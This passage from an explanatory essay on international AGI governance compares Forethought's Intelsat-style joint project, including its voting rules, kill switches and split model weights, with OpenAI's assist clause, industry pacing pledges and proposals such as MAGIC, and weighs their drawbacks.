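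The United States could therefore make any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the contractor, releasing a model or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes. To reach that, the United States would need another 14.7% of the total vote, which is just under a third of the other members' votes and almost the same fraction as it needed in the early Intelsat.

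In the main text, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix leaves out this condition. Companies can own equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, and could pass major decisions by itself under the draft treaty. With the condition, it would still need five other founding members to agree.

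Founding members' powers to stop work would be more equal than their votes. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and every founding member's leaders would have access to kill switches. Forethought doesn't make clear whether one government could use the switches alone. If it's technically feasible, each founding member would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. So any four could keep the model locked, and the eight allies could unlock it without the United States.

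These protections are the strongest part of the plan, but the draft treaty doesn't mention them either. They would also be hard to maintain, because a model has to be unlocked to run, and the American government could disable a kill switch on its own territory much as it overrode its wartime promises to Britain on atomic research. It couldn't so easily disable switches in other countries, which is a good reason to keep a large share of the computers there.

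The contracted company would also have a lot of influence. Its engineers would understand the training run better than the governors, who would represent countries with more than 1% of the investment. Governments can cancel a contract, but they would need their own technical staff to know when they should.

The analogy with Intelsat is probably weakest on the timing of the renegotiation. Intelsat's allies gained power as American dominance declined. Forethought's treaty could delay the permanent agreement until five years after AGI is developed, or until 2045 if that came first. By then the United States might have an even bigger lead and little reason to accept a smaller vote. Forethought acknowledged in 2025 that growing American dominance would make such a trade less likely. Allies who want more power later should therefore write the new voting shares into the first agreement.

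### When one developer promises to help another

A joint project could also begin with one company joining another's. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The companies would agree on the details case by case. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

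The clause doesn't specify who decides whether a project qualifies. OpenAI would presumably decide, although it would have the most to lose by saying yes. It would also have poor evidence, because a competitor has good reason to hide its progress. If an honest estimate of the rival's chances were 55%, an executive who wanted to keep competing could call it 45%, and few outsiders would know enough to object. Whether a rival is "value-aligned" is even easier to dispute.

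OpenAI's nonprofit parent might be able to insist. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, and its safety committee can require the company to reduce risks. But the nonprofit would still rely largely on OpenAI for information, so an evaluator with inside access to both companies, like the access METR has had to several developers, would be a better judge.

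The clause also doesn't settle who would be in charge afterwards. "Assisting" suggests the other developer would lead, but OpenAI could still bargain over the use of its computers and staff. The other developer could refuse the help, since it never promised anything.

OpenAI may now be less committed to the idea. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026. The new principles don't mention stepping aside for a rival, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The original charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company seems to have formally kept the promise while talking about it less.

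### Sharing the pace instead of the project

Companies could coordinate on how fast they develop AI without building anything together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, warns that automated AI research could outrun human control. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. It doesn't say who should set the pace, how to measure it or who could order a slowdown. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

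Dario Amodei called for slower development in his own September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed global cooperation, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and outside evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to host. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) refers to "new commitments" from the companies' leaders, but neither company gave a competitor any say over its training or releases.

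Even if AI companies coordinated fully, they would jointly make only a few of the decisions that partners in a joint project have to make. They might agree on a limit to computing power or on when to pause, but each would still choose its own goals, hire its own staff, keep its own discoveries and decide what to sell. This makes an agreement easier to reach than a joint project, although companies that promise each other to slow down face more antitrust risk than those that only share safety findings.

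They would also need a shared way to measure progress. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using this to measure pace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so a lower score is better. But scores are comparable only if companies test on the same text. They also measure the first stage of training, while Petropoulos and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that much recent progress came from later stages. A company could therefore make its model far more capable while staying within a perplexity limit.

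It's also unclear who would apply the measure. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in September that leading companies had privately discussed creating a safety body. If they funded and governed it themselves, it might resemble the Frontier Model Forum, which can't stop a member's work.

Governments have made some progress since October, mostly on narrower questions. On 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, joined a call for AI security organised by the French president. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. A way to interrupt a model is useful, but it gives no one else a right to stop the model if only the developer can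 use it.

A week later, the United States and nine partners announced an agreement to protect AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The signatories included Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, all of which Forethought would make founding members of its project. The agreement covers theft, smuggling and infrastructure, not joint research. VOA also reported that American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but that it wasn't yet operating. Without such a system, the two countries are probably a long way from sharing control of a training run.

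### Would the leading laboratories join?

A laboratory that already leads the field has little reason to share its work with governments and competitors. Under MAGIC it would have no legal alternative, because its own largest training runs would be banned. But Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside how governments would agree on such a ban, which leaves most of the problem unsolved.

Forethought's proposal would offer companies contracts for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise manage, but only the winners would find this attractive. Suppose three laboratories each value their independent frontier business at 5 and the project's only contract at 12, and the losers get nothing. If each has an equal chance of winning, the project's expected value to each is 4, so all three would oppose it. They would accept it if each loser received compensation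 of at least 1.5. Dividing the work among several companies, which the proposal allows, might also help, but rivals would again have to coordinate.

Governments can also put pressure on companies and on each other. Forethought says the United States depends on allies for AI much more than it did for satellites, since Dutch and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips that it can't easily replace. Those allies could threaten to withhold supplies unless they got a share of control. Forethought says such threats seem unlikely today, but expects countries to behave differently if they believe AGI is close and they might lose all influence.

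A less drastic option is for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI products to their combined markets only after safety tests and independent audits. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest this in an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The approach might work without American support, but it would get companies to accept tests rather than hand over control of their research.

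### Slow decisions and concentrated power

Critics can object that an international project would be too slow. Ho and colleagues accept that broad membership tends to delay standards, and suggest that smaller groups might have to handle urgent risks first. Forethought points to Intelsat, whose founders signed an agreement two years after Congress authorised the American side and achieved global coverage five years after that. Five years was quick for satellites but is a very long time in AI.

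Slow decisions matter less if a project has no competitors. This is one of the main arguments for giving a project a monopoly, since it could pause for months without losing its lead. But the argument depends on the ban on rival projects working wherever rivals could operate. The European CERN for AI would have no monopoly, so it would need to decide about as quickly as the companies it competed with. This is partly why Petropoulos and colleagues give its managers control of daily decisions.

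A monopoly also concentrates power, which Forethought lists among the main drawbacks compared with well-regulated private companies. It replies that the realistic alternative might be one government controlling AGI by itself, and that several democracies would demand checks on one another. This is a good argument for the kill switches and shared keys, but a weaker one for a project in which one country could make all the ordinary decisions. Those could include the budget and the choice of experiments, which may determine what kind of model exists by the time the members vote on releasing it.

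Centralisation could harm the research too. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of approaches would probably produce faster progress on safety. They suggest an alternative to a single site: a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each of which could choose its own scientific direction. This would preserve some competition between ideas, but each additional site would add another place from which a model could be stolen.

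Theft is a problem even for a small coalition. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, an online copy of Forethought's 2025 report, argued that the difficulty of preventing the technology from spreading might outweigh all the advantages of a joint project. Forethought's later plan partly addresses this by including the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and by splitting the encrypted weights. But the other four founding members, which Forethought wants because they are essential to making chips, are not part of Five Eyes.
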